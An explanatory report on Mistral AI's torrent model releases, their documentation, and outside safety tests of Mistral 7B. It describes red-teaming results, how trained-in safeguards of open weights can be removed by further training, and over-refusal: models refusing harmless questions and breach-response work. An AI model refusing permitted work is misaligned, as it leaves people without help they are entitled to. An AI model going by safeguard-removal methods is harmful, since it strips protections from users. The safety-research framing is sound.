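# Mistral AI's torrent releases and the growth of its safety documentation, 2023 to 2026

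## What is a magnet-link release, and what documents usually come with a model?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral AI now lists them as chief executive, chief science officer and chief technology officer. The company owes its reputation largely to open weights. For many of its models, it publishes the parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. It usually keeps the training data private. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private too, and customers send their requests to the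 model over the internet.

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link is a short text string that identifies a file and lets anyone fetch it from other users over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Mistral released several later models the same way. pnote.eu's *Link drop is all you need* joked that the company deserved an Oscar for the most minimalist AI launch, which consisted of one link to 14.5 gigabytes of data instead of a demonstration.

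### How the link finds the file

A magnet link identifies the content itself rather than a location, such as a folder on a particular server, as an ordinary download link does. The user's software then has to find computers that have the content.

*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes how the publisher's software prepares a file for sharing. The software cuts the file into pieces and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and changing a single byte of the data gives a different hash. The software then puts the piece hashes into a list with the file names and sizes, and hashes the list to produce the info-hash. For Mistral 7B, the info-hash was `208b101a0f51514ecf285885a8b0f6fb1a1e4d7d`.

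*Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) specifies that the info-hash is the only required part of a magnet link. A display name is optional, as are the addresses of trackers, which are servers that list the computers currently sharing a file. Mistral's link included the display name "mistral-7B-v0.1" and two trackers.

When a user opens the link, the BitTorrent program asks the trackers named in it for peers, the other computers in the exchange. If the link names no tracker, the program uses a distributed hash table, a directory spread over the users' own machines. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes the search. Every machine in the directory has a random 160-bit identifier, from the same range as the info-hashes. The distance between two numbers is their xor, the number whose binary digits are 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree.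 In a four-bit version, 1010 is at distance 2 from 1000 (the xor is 0010) and at distance 8 from 0010 (the xor is 1000). The program asks the machines it knows whose identifiers are closest to the info-hash. They reply with peers for that file or, if they have none, with the contact details of closer machines, and the program repeats the question until it can get no closer. It then adds its own address to the directory so that later users can find it.

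Once it has a peer, the program fetches the list of piece hashes, hashes that list and compares the result with the info-hash in the link. If the two match, it downloads the pieces from whichever peers have them and checks each against the list. It also uploads finished pieces to other peers. The publisher's computer has to supply the whole file at first, but it can disconnect once other peers hold a full copy between them.

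### What the hash proves

The checks establish only that the file on the user's disk is byte-for-byte identical to the file used to create the link. No peer can substitute an altered version without detection.

Mistral's link used the older version of BitTorrent, which relies on SHA-1, a hash function with a known weakness. Google's researchers produced a SHA-1 collision, a pair of different files with the same hash, which prompted work on a new version of BitTorrent using the stronger SHA-256, according to libtorrent's *BitTorrent v2*. The weakness poses little practical risk for a model release, because in a collision attack the attacker prepares both files in advance and so would have to be the publisher. Anyone else would have to forge a match for an existing file, which is much harder.

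The hash doesn't show who made the file. Anyone with a copy of the data can generate a link to it, and the link format has no field for a signature. People knew that Mistral 7B came from Mistral because the link appeared on Mistral's Twitter account. The format also has no fields for a licence, a description of the model or its known dangers. A publisher can include a licence or a text file in the download, but the protocol doesn't require either.

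An early page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, illustrates what it was like to have only the link. Hugging Face's *mistral-7B-v0.1*, which an outsider wrote, records that Mistral released the model "with no further information". It lists the architecture (32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), which was available because a program needs those settings to run the model. For the amount of training data, it repeats a guess then circulating on Twitter, "potentially, up to 8T tokens". The usage instructions are also tentative and begin with "probably".

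### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can repair it, restrict it or switch it off for everyone at once, which is impossible with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because users keep the model on their own computers or cloud accounts and can continue sharing it. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

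Publishers can't recall weights that others have already downloaded, however they were distributed. Deleting a model from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove existing copies. BitTorrent makes removal slightly harder, because there is no page to delete. Loewenstern and Norberg write that "each peer becomes a tracker". If every peer went offline, the link would stop working, but anyone with a stored copy could revive it under the same info-hash.

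Mistral presents this permanence as a benefit. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that business customers worry about losing access to closed models. This had happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Once weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access". That is an advantage for a bank or a hospital, but the same permanence worries safety researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a developer should not release a model if it cannot do so safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a less strict approach based on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under either approach, the developer has to assess the risk before uploading the weights, and any documentation meant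 to show that it did so also has to come before the upload.

### Which guardrails come with the weights

Developers commonly publish a model in two forms, base and instruct. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions in the same style. An instruct model is the base model after further training to follow instructions. Developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests during this further training.

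Such refusals are one type of guardrail, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. Guardrails can be trained into the model, as refusals are, or written into the system prompt, a text placed before the user's message to steer the model's behaviour. A guardrail can also be a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or acceptable so that the surrounding software can block the harmful ones.

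Only the trained-in guardrail is part of the weights. Anyone who runs the weights alone writes the system prompt or omits it, and no classifier runs unless they install one. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model, which is what an open-weight release provides, to an engine that needs a chassis, wheels and steering before it can go anywhere. The paper counts guardrails and monitoring among the parts that surround the engine.

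The trained-in guardrail is not secure either. A user can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, or can start from the base model if the developer has published that too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and recommends that developers test, before release, what a model can do after being deliberately retrained for harm. Closed models have weaknesses too. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Developers usually respond by layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one catches what another misses, but the developer of a downloaded model controls only the training layer.

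Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, a statement dated 27 September 2023, argues that people who build applications on open weights "can customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire", while users of closed models must accept the provider's choices. A later incident gives this argument some support. Nolan reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to a breach of their servers, but the models refused much of the work and the team switched to an open Chinese one. But builders who are expected to supply their own guardrails need to know what the model does without them.

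### Model cards, technical reports and system cards

The model card is the standard place for such information. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it after researchers had found commercial face-recognition systems failing disproportionately on darker-skinned women, a fault that came to light only once the systems were in use. Their card is a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

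- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as the groups of people or conditions across which results may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The ethical considerations section covers what the developer did to reduce risks, what harms remain possible and whether an outside board reviewed the model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

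*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) designed its template for narrower systems. Its worked examples are a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, neither of which could produce instructions for making a weapon. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which matter most for a general-purpose model.

Hugging Face adopted the model card as a text file shown on a model's page. Over half of the site's repositories have incomplete documentation, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, though the most popular models do better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. They found a card for 99.6% of them, safety-specific fields for 75.2%, and an acceptable use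 policy, which states what users may not do with the model, for 21.2%. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports weaker safety coverage. Across 100 cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half. The samples differ, and different definitions probably explain some of the gap too, since Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, which can appear in a card that has little safety information. They also found that popularity made no difference, as widely used models, including Mistral's, had both thin and thorough cards.

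A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how well the model performs. There is no required template, so a report can run to dozens of pages and contain nothing on safety.

A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and interfaces around the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues trace the idea to Meta and say that OpenAI and Anthropic publish such cards for their leading models, with results from safety tests and outside evaluators. The format suits a company that runs the product itself, because a developer that releases weights does not know what system they will be used in. That developer can still report how the model behaves alone and after malicious retraining.

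Much of what Mistral publishes appears on a model page, which may be a launch post, a Hugging Face card or an entry in its developer documentation.

### Seven kinds of safety information

Documentation for different releases is better compared item by item than by page count, because a developer can add many pages of capability documentation, such as architecture details and benchmark scores, without adding anything about harm. An item counts as documented even if the answer is unwelcome, as when a developer writes "this model has no guardrails."

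1. Intended use and limits. The developer states what the model is for, what it is unsuitable for and where it is known to fail. With many open models this is only advice. Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence which, Chae and colleagues argue, leaves no legal room for restrictions on use.
2. Guardrails. The developer states which protections it trained into the weights and which ones the user has to add.
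3. Measured risk evaluation. This means a test of harmful behaviour or dangerous capability, with a result and enough about the method for a reader to interpret it. One example is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A warning that the model "may generate harmful content" does not qualify. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on that sort of disclaimer.
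4. Outside testing. A named party other than the developer has examined the model, ideally before release, and readers can learn what it found. This may include red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.
5. Evidence that mitigations work. Describing a filter is different from showing that harmful output falls when the filter is on. For open weights the more telling result is how much of a trained-in guardrail remains after someone tries to remove it.
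6. The rule for deciding release. The developer says in advance what test result would lead it to delay or withhold a model. *Beyond the Binary* asks for "concrete, testable safety criteria" here, in place of general principles.
7. Training data. The developer describes what the model learned from, how it gathered the material and what it filtered out. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some data is proprietary and asked for basic details even then. For general-purpose models on the European market, a public summary has since become a legal duty.

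## What did Mistral publish with each torrent, and how soon?

Between September 2023 and September 2024, Mistral released at least four models by magnet link. It published a launch post for each within a week of posting the link, and a paper for three of them within about a month.

| Model | Link posted | Download | In the torrent | Licence | Launch post | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 Sept 2023 | 14.5 GB | weights, settings, tokenizer, RELEASE file | Apache 2.0 | 27 Sept 2023 (same day) | 10 Oct 2023 (13 days) |
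| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 Dec 2023 | 93 GB | weights, RELEASE file | Apache 2.0 | 11 Dec 2023 (3 days) | 8 Jan 2024 (31 days) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 10 Apr 2024 | 281 GB | four files | Apache 2.0 | 17 Apr 2024 (7 days) | none |
| Pixtral 12B | 11 Sept 2024 | about 25 GB | weights | Apache 2.0 | 17 Sept 2024 (6 days) | 9 Oct 2024 (28 days) |

Delays are counted from the day Mistral posted the torrent link. Sizes are in decimal gigabytes (a billion bytes each). Some reports use the binary gigabyte, which is about 7% larger, and so list Mixtral 8x7B at 87 GB and Mixtral 8x22B at 262 GB.

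Mistral 7B is the release best known for arriving with nothing but a link, yet it had the shortest wait for a launch post.

### Mistral 7B: one link and two posts

Mistral posted the launch tweet at 03:44 UTC on 27 September, which was 05:44 in Paris and 23:44 the previous evening in New York. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* puts the tweet on Tuesday 26 September, which is correct in US time, while Mistral dated its own posts Wednesday 27 September. The time can be calculated from the tweet's ID, 1706877320844509405, which appears in a link on a user's copy of the model on Hugging Face. Dividing the ID by 2^22 and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds between a fixed moment in November 2010 and the time of posting.

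The tweet contained no explanation, but Mistral published two posts later the same day. One was the statement on open models, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, which also announced a GitHub repository and a Discord channel for users. 404 Media quotes this post and describes it as published alongside the model. The other, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), was a technical introduction. Both were online within 18 hours of the link, since SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023), last updated at 17:37 New York time that day, draws on them.

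In the technical post, Mistral compared the model with Meta's Llama models, then the leading open family, and re-ran every test itself so that the scores would be comparable. It listed the benchmarks and how many worked examples each prompt contained, and noted two places where its method differed from Meta's. It also introduced an instruct version, trained on instruction datasets already public on Hugging Face. The post doesn't describe the base model's training data. It now includes an acknowledgment that the instruct version has no moderation mechanism, which was missing at first. According to 404 Media, Mistral added this passage after an outside researcher posted examples of the model's answers.

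The paper, *Mistral 7B*, came out on 10 October, 13 days after the link, according to a reader's summary of the same title (chanys, 2023). Its abstract covers much the same ground as the launch post, including the two design features, the comparisons with Llama and the licence. It adds that the instruct version beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model in both human and automated evaluations. The paper gives no details of the pretraining datasets either, as chanys complained.

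### What users could work out from the files

For the first hours, anyone curious about Mistral 7B had only the download. Copies that users later put on Hugging Face suggest what was in it. One of them, lachiewyoung's *mistral-7b-b1.58*, keeps what look like the original file names: a large weights file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a 202-byte settings file called params.json and a text file called RELEASE.

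Those 202 bytes gave away most of the architecture. The community page on Hugging Face reproduced them and guessed that the model resembled Llama 2. Arithmetic supports the guess. In a Llama-style model each layer has two main parts: attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. With the published settings, the count of parameters goes like this:

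- Attention needs two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024, or 41.9 million parameters per layer.
- The feed-forward network needs three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, or 176.2 million per layer.
- Over 32 layers, the two parts come to 6.98 billion.
- Two tables that translate between 32,000 tokens and the model's internal vectors add 0.26 billion.

The total is 7.24 billion parameters, the number Hugging Face shows for the copied model. Mistral's post rounds this up to 7.3 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the model would fill 14.5 GB, the size of the download. The torrent therefore had room for only one model, so the instruct version must have been distributed separately.

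The settings also showed knowledgeable readers the two design features that Mistral would describe in its post. The file lists 32 query heads, which are used to search earlier text, but only 8 key-value heads, which hold what is searched. Four query heads share each key-value head, which makes the model run faster. This is called grouped-query attention. The entry "sliding_window: 4096" means that each layer can use at most the last 4,096 tokens. Readers had to wait for the post to learn what these features achieved. Mistral reported, for example, that the window doubled the speed on sequences of 16,000 tokens and halved the memory needed for stored context on sequences of 8,192.

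The settings don't include the maximum prompt length, which SiliconANGLE later gave as 8,000 tokens. For running the model, the community page had only Meta's example script for Llama 2, copyright notice included, and an invitation to readers to "figure this out together". Mistral soon published its own reference code, which made that script unnecessary.

Users could not tell from the weights file, however, how much text the model was trained on or where the text came from. The Twitter guess of up to 8 trillion tokens was posted at 08:32 UTC, according to the tweet's ID, not quite five hours after the release. The launch post and the paper followed soon, but they left these questions about the training data unanswered, and neither confirmed or corrected the guess.

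### Mixtral 8x7B: a weekend without documents

Mistral tweeted its second torrent link at 15:44 UTC on Friday 8 December 2023. The time comes from the tweet's ID, which is preserved in a re-upload on Hugging Face. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral posted the link "with no additional context" and published a full write-up three days later, on Monday 11 December.

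Some later accounts merge the dates of the torrent link and the blog post. For instance, noze's *Mixtral* says Mistral posted the link on 11 December with no blog post, but the blog post appeared that day. This leaves out the weekend between the two, the only time the model was undocumented. During that weekend, The Decoder's *Mixtral* reported that there were no benchmarks, blog posts or articles about the model, and could say only which software library Mistral was thought to have used to train it.

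The best clue to the model's design was the torrent's name, "mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen", which suggested a mixture of experts with a context of about 32,000 tokens. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. Reddit users quoted by VentureBeat correctly worked out that there were eight experts, with two active per token. They also called the model a "scaled-down GPT-4", based on leaks about GPT-4 that OpenAI had not confirmed.

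The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the model has 46.7 billion. Mistral 7B has 5.64 billion parameters in its feed-forward networks and 1.60 billion elsewhere. Mixtral has eight sets of these feed-forward networks, called experts, but only one set of the other parameters. Each token passes through two experts, so it uses 12.9 billion parameters.

The user who copied the Mixtral-8x7B weights to Hugging Face had to split them into 11 pieces to get under the site's file-size limit. Anyone who downloaded them had to rejoin the pieces and check the result against a hash in the RELEASE file. Mistral then uploaded its own copy, and the user added a notice directing people to it. A copy of Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* warns that Hugging Face's standard library could not yet load the official weights.

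Monday's write-up gave the licence and benchmark results. Mistral reported that Mixtral beat both the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, and ran six times faster than Llama 2. Mixtral, which Mistral had released by magnet link, was the company's second-best model. Willison noted that Mistral's new paid platform already offered a stronger one, Mistral-medium, whose weights the company had kept private.

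### Mixtral 8x22B and Pixtral 12B: a longer wait

On 10 April, Willison (2024) called the bare link Mistral's "now standard operating procedure" in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*. The only technical detail he gave was the context length, 65,536 tokens, which he attributed to rumours on Twitter. The Decoder also relied on early users in *Mixtral 8x22B*, and said that a proper announcement would follow. The announcement came a week after the link, the longest delay of the four.

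In the meantime, users estimated the model's size from the download. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI drops new mixture of experts model with a torrent link* listed four files totalling 262 GB and cited a Reddit estimate of 130 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active. The estimate may have come from dividing 262 GB by two bytes per parameter, which gives 131 billion. If so, it was too low, because the 262 was in binary gigabytes. Willison reported 281 billion bytes, which suggests about 140 billion parameters.

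Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face soon after posting the link, and people without the hardware to run such a large model could try it online through the hosting company Together AI. The Hugging Face listing included one piece of safety information, a note that the model was pretrained and had no moderation mechanisms.

Pixtral 12B, Mistral's first model to accept images as well as text, also came by torrent. In *Pixtral 12B*, dated 11 September, Willison (2024) describes an "otherwise unlabeled link" in "now classic Mistral style" and recommends a 25 GB community copy on Hugging Face as more useful. This time Mistral provided information beyond the link. It presented the model the same day at an event in San Francisco, where it gave the context length (128,000 tokens), the image size the model handles and the licence. The release notes of its open-source tokenizer library explained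 how the model marks images in its input. Mistral did not publish the launch post until six days after the link.

### How the press and developers received the links

Most of the early reaction was admiring. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B the same week that Google launched its Gemini models with polished videos, and viewers were already accusing Google of editing and staging one of them. VentureBeat called Mistral's link the equivalent of a mic drop and contrasted it with what Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, described as "an over-rehearsed professional release video talking about a revolution in AI". Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5* quoted a commentator who praised the absence of a blog or "sizzle" and thought Mistral knew its main audience was engineers.

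Others saw it as promotion. Willison called the bare link "a neat marketing trick", and the open-source advocate Jay Scambler told VentureBeat that the buzz was probably the point. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, said that Mistral was well known for releasing models "without any paper, blog, code or press release". But Mistral had released only one earlier model by torrent, and it had published two blog posts and code the same day. Its later releases came closer to Eliabayev's description.

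The praise is weak evidence that users had the information they needed. Much of it came from people who posted within hours of a link, before any official results were available, and who were applauding the style of the launch.

404 Media, the main critic of Mistral 7B, found it hard not to read the tweet as an ideological statement. It reported that supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, were delighted. Paul Röttger, the safety researcher whose examples had prompted Mistral's added note, complained more specifically that the company's announcements had not mentioned safety at all. His objection would have applied equally to a conventional launch with the same posts.

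### Licences, and the move to ordinary hosting

All four models released by torrent carry the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Model weights*, a page of Mistral AI's developer documentation. That licence is among the freest that Mistral used in the period. Codestral, a programming model released in May 2024, came under a stricter licence that barred people from supplying it commercially, even free of charge. Willison (2024) credited the company for calling that model "open-weights" rather than open source. Mistral Large and Pixtral Large have a research licence.

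In the launch post for Mistral 7B, its first torrent release, Mistral thanked Hugging Face's staff and the cloud teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their "intense help" in making the model compatible with their systems. That work must have started before the launch, which suggests that the unexplained tweet was the first step in a prepared release. On Pixtral's first day, VentureBeat's *Pixtral 12B is here* could direct readers to Hugging Face and GitHub, and the torrent was by then just another way to get the files.

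Pixtral is the last release with a well-attested magnet link. Mistral launched Mistral Small 3 on 30 January 2025 with a full post, *Mistral Small 3* (Mistral AI, 2025), and it is unclear whether the company also posted a magnet link. Willison (2025), in *Mistral Small 3*, found the model already available through Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. He also noted that earlier Small models had carried the research licence, and that Mistral now promised to return to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models. For the next version, The Decoder's *Mistral launches improved Small 3.1 multimodal model* directed readers to Hugging Face for the download. Plushcap's list of Mistral's posts on X suggests that by late 2025 the company was announcing new models in ordinary sentences.

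With Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, Mistral reversed the order and first opened the model to customers as a preview. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights through Hugging Face three weeks later, on 29 October. A long post, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, accompanied them. Outsiders could therefore try an earlier version of the model and read about it before anyone could download it. Mistral kept training the model between the preview and the release, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Results from the preview were therefore measured on a somewhat different model from the one people can now download.

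## How did Mistral 7B respond to harmful requests, and what guardrails did Mistral offer?

The original instruct version of Mistral 7B answered most of the harmful requests that outside researchers put to it. By 5 October 2023, Mistral had published a system prompt that made the model refuse far more often. The test results in this section date from 2023 and early 2024.

### The first tests

Paul Röttger, of Bocconi University in Milan, compiled a list of 178 questions with Mistral 7B's answers. 404 Media drew on this list and also ran its own test of the model. The two tests covered murder and assault, suicide, illegal drugs, racial discrimination and ethnic cleansing, and in each category the model gave practical instructions or supporting arguments.

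Mistral 7B refused some harmful requests, but not consistently. In 404 Media's trial, it answered a question about assaulting a stranger but refused one about domestic violence. If the instruct version's training data included refusals, they may explain the uneven results.

404 Media calls the model "Mistral-7B-v0.1", which is the name of the base model, but Röttger was probably testing the instruct version. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and according to a footnote, the team shared the model's unsafe answers with Mistral. The note that Mistral then added to its launch post is also about the instruct version.

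Even with one answer per category, a list of this kind can show that a model will give dangerous answers. But readers can't tell how often Mistral 7B did so, because 404 Media didn't report how the researcher chose the questions or how many the model refused. Without a comparison model, they also can't tell whether Mistral 7B was unusual or typical of open models in 2023. 404 Media compared it only with Google, whose first result for a question about killing a spouse was a domestic violence helpline. 404 Media also acknowledged that such models draw on information already available online.

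Röttger and colleagues wrote 200 unsafe questions and put them to three models, using settings that make a model give the same answer every time. Mistral 7B Instruct, tested on 28 September, fully complied with 128 of the questions (64%). OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with one, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with none.

In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) compared 15 models on 100 requests that almost any application should refuse. Three trained annotators labelled every answer. Without a system prompt, 49% of Mistral 7B's answers were unsafe, the fourth-highest share of the 15. The rate ranged from 35% for child abuse to 65% for scams and fraud, with illegal items, physical harm and self-harm in between. (The paper's text also gives an overall figure of 46%, but the results for the five areas average 49%.) Among the other open models,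 the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers and Falcon gave one, while 69% of Dolly v2's answers were unsafe. Mistral 7B was therefore among the less safe open models of its time, but not an outlier.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen worked on both. But they used different questions and scoring rules, and both found the same large gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 2, which Mistral had chosen as its main rival.

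### What Mistral said about moderation

Mistral AI's added note admitted the lack of moderation and called the instruct version a "quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune. The company also said it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. The instruct version's model card, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*, has similar wording under "Limitations".

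Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* states that the model is a pretrained base model and "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. That reason doesn't apply to the instruct version, which Mistral could have trained to refuse harmful requests.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, defended the decision at a conference on 4 October. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that the best way to make AI safe is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. He compared models to programming languages, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. In his view, application developers are responsible for safe distribution, and Mistral's duty is to give them tools for adding guardrails.

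The argument is strongest when a business builds a product on the model, and weaker when someone downloads the weights and prompts the model directly, because then there is no application maker to take responsibility.

It also doesn't address Röttger's main complaint, which was about disclosure. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them. If Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, he said, it should have said so explicitly from the start, especially as it was presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety was a key design principle.

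Mistral had argued at launch that open models let outsiders audit AI systems for flaws. Röttger's test supports that argument. He examined the model within about a day of its release, and Mistral responded quickly, though only by changing the documentation and offering a prompt.

### The system prompt in the Mistral 7B paper

The guardrails section of the 10 October paper contains the first safety testing that Mistral published in a paper. In it, Mistral recommends an optional system prompt of four short sentences. They tell the model to assist with care, respect and truth, to be as useful as possible "yet securely", to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content, and to promote fairness and positivity. The prompt does not mention specific harms such as weapons or self-harm.

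Mistral tested the system prompt on 175 unsafe requests and reported that the model declined all of them. The paper doesn't list the requests, identify which harms they covered or define a refusal. It also gives no refusal rate without the system prompt, so readers can't tell how much difference the prompt made.

*Safe Prompt*, a page of Mistral AI's developer documentation, describes what appears to be the same test and thanks "the community" for providing the requests, without naming the contributors. An earlier version of the documentation offered the model's answers "on demand", because some readers might find them upsetting. Quetzalcoatl-homotopy asked how to obtain them in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *On-demand answers available?*.

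The paper also measures what the prompt costs in helpfulness, using MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of 10. Mistral ran it ten times for each setting:

| System prompt | Mean MT-Bench score of Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|
| None | 6.84 |
| Mistral's | 6.58 |
| Llama 2's | 6.38 |

Mistral's prompt lowered the score by 0.26 points, or about 4%, and Llama 2's prompt lowered it by 0.46. The standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.07, so these differences are larger than the variation between runs. Mistral had advertised the instruct model as better than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scores 6.65. Mistral's model scores higher than that without a guardrail prompt, but slightly lower with Mistral's prompt.

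MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary tasks, so it is a poor test of whether a guardrail makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The paper gives one example of such a question, how to "kill" a program on a Linux computer, where "kill" is the usual technical term for "stop". With their system prompts on, Mistral 7B answered and Llama 2 refused, but one example can't establish how often either model refuses harmless questions.

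### How well the prompt worked in outside tests

Röttger and colleagues measured both how often the model answered unsafe questions and how often it refused safe ones. Alongside the 200 unsafe questions, they wrote 250 safe ones that use alarming words innocently or touch on sensitive subjects. They tested the same instruct model again on 5 October, this time with Mistral's prompt. Two annotators judged each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance.

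| Model and system prompt | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial refusal | Unsafe: full compliance | Safe: full or partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, none | 23.5% | 12.5% | 64% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral's | 87.5% | 9% | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 29.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, Meta's original | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, standard | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

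Mistral's prompt cut the number of unsafe questions the model fully complied with from 128 to 7. It also raised the number of safe questions the model at least partly refused from 4 to 47, out of 250. Meta withdrew Llama 2's original system prompt after Röttger's team and others criticised that model for refusing too much.

The seven remaining failures included help with theft and fraud, and arguments for discriminating against trans and disabled people. With the same prompt, the model refused near-identical requests aimed at other groups. Röttger and colleagues concluded that system prompts were "a crude and inconsistent method" of steering the models they tested, though they thought better prompts or more capable models might improve the results.

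Vidgen and colleagues used Mistral's prompt on all 15 models they tested. It worked unusually well on Mistral 7B, reducing the model's share of unsafe answers to 10%. The average across all the models fell much less, from 25% to 16%, and one model became slightly worse.

Neither result matches the perfect score in Mistral's paper, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the model complied with 3.5% of unsafe requests, as in Röttger's test, the probability of it declining 175 in a row would be 0.965^175, or about 1 in 500. Mistral's requests may have been easier to recognise as harmful, or Mistral may have adjusted the prompt until the model refused them all. Outsiders can't find out unless Mistral publishes the requests.

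### The model as its own moderator

The paper also proposes using Mistral 7B to classify messages. A developer gives the model a "self-reflection" prompt with either a user's message or one of the model's own answers. The model labels the text as acceptable or puts it in one of three categories: illegal activities, such as terrorism, child abuse or fraud; hateful, harassing or violent content; and unqualified advice on legal, medical or financial matters. The developer chooses which categories to block.

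Mistral tested Mistral 7B as a moderator on a hand-picked set of prompts, half ordinary and half adversarial. It reported that 99.4% of the messages the model let through were acceptable (precision) and that the model let through 95.6% of all acceptable messages (recall). Mistral counted acceptable messages as the positives, whereas moderation tests usually count harmful ones.

If half of 1,000 messages were harmful, as in Mistral's balanced set, the model would pass 478 of the 500 acceptable messages (95.6%) and wrongly flag the other 22. Those 478 would make up 99.4% of the 481 messages it passed. The other 3 would be harmful, and it would catch the remaining 497 harmful messages. A reader who assumed the usual definition would reverse the errors and think the model missed 22 harmful messages and flagged 3 acceptable ones.

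Most real services receive a much smaller share of harmful messages. If the model's error rates stayed the same, the results per 1,000 messages would change as follows:

| Assumed number of harmful messages | Harmful messages passed | Acceptable messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 22 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 42 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 44 | 81% |

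On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, about four in five flags would be false alarms. That might be acceptable for a forum where a person reviews each flagged post, but software that automatically blocked flagged messages would irritate customers.

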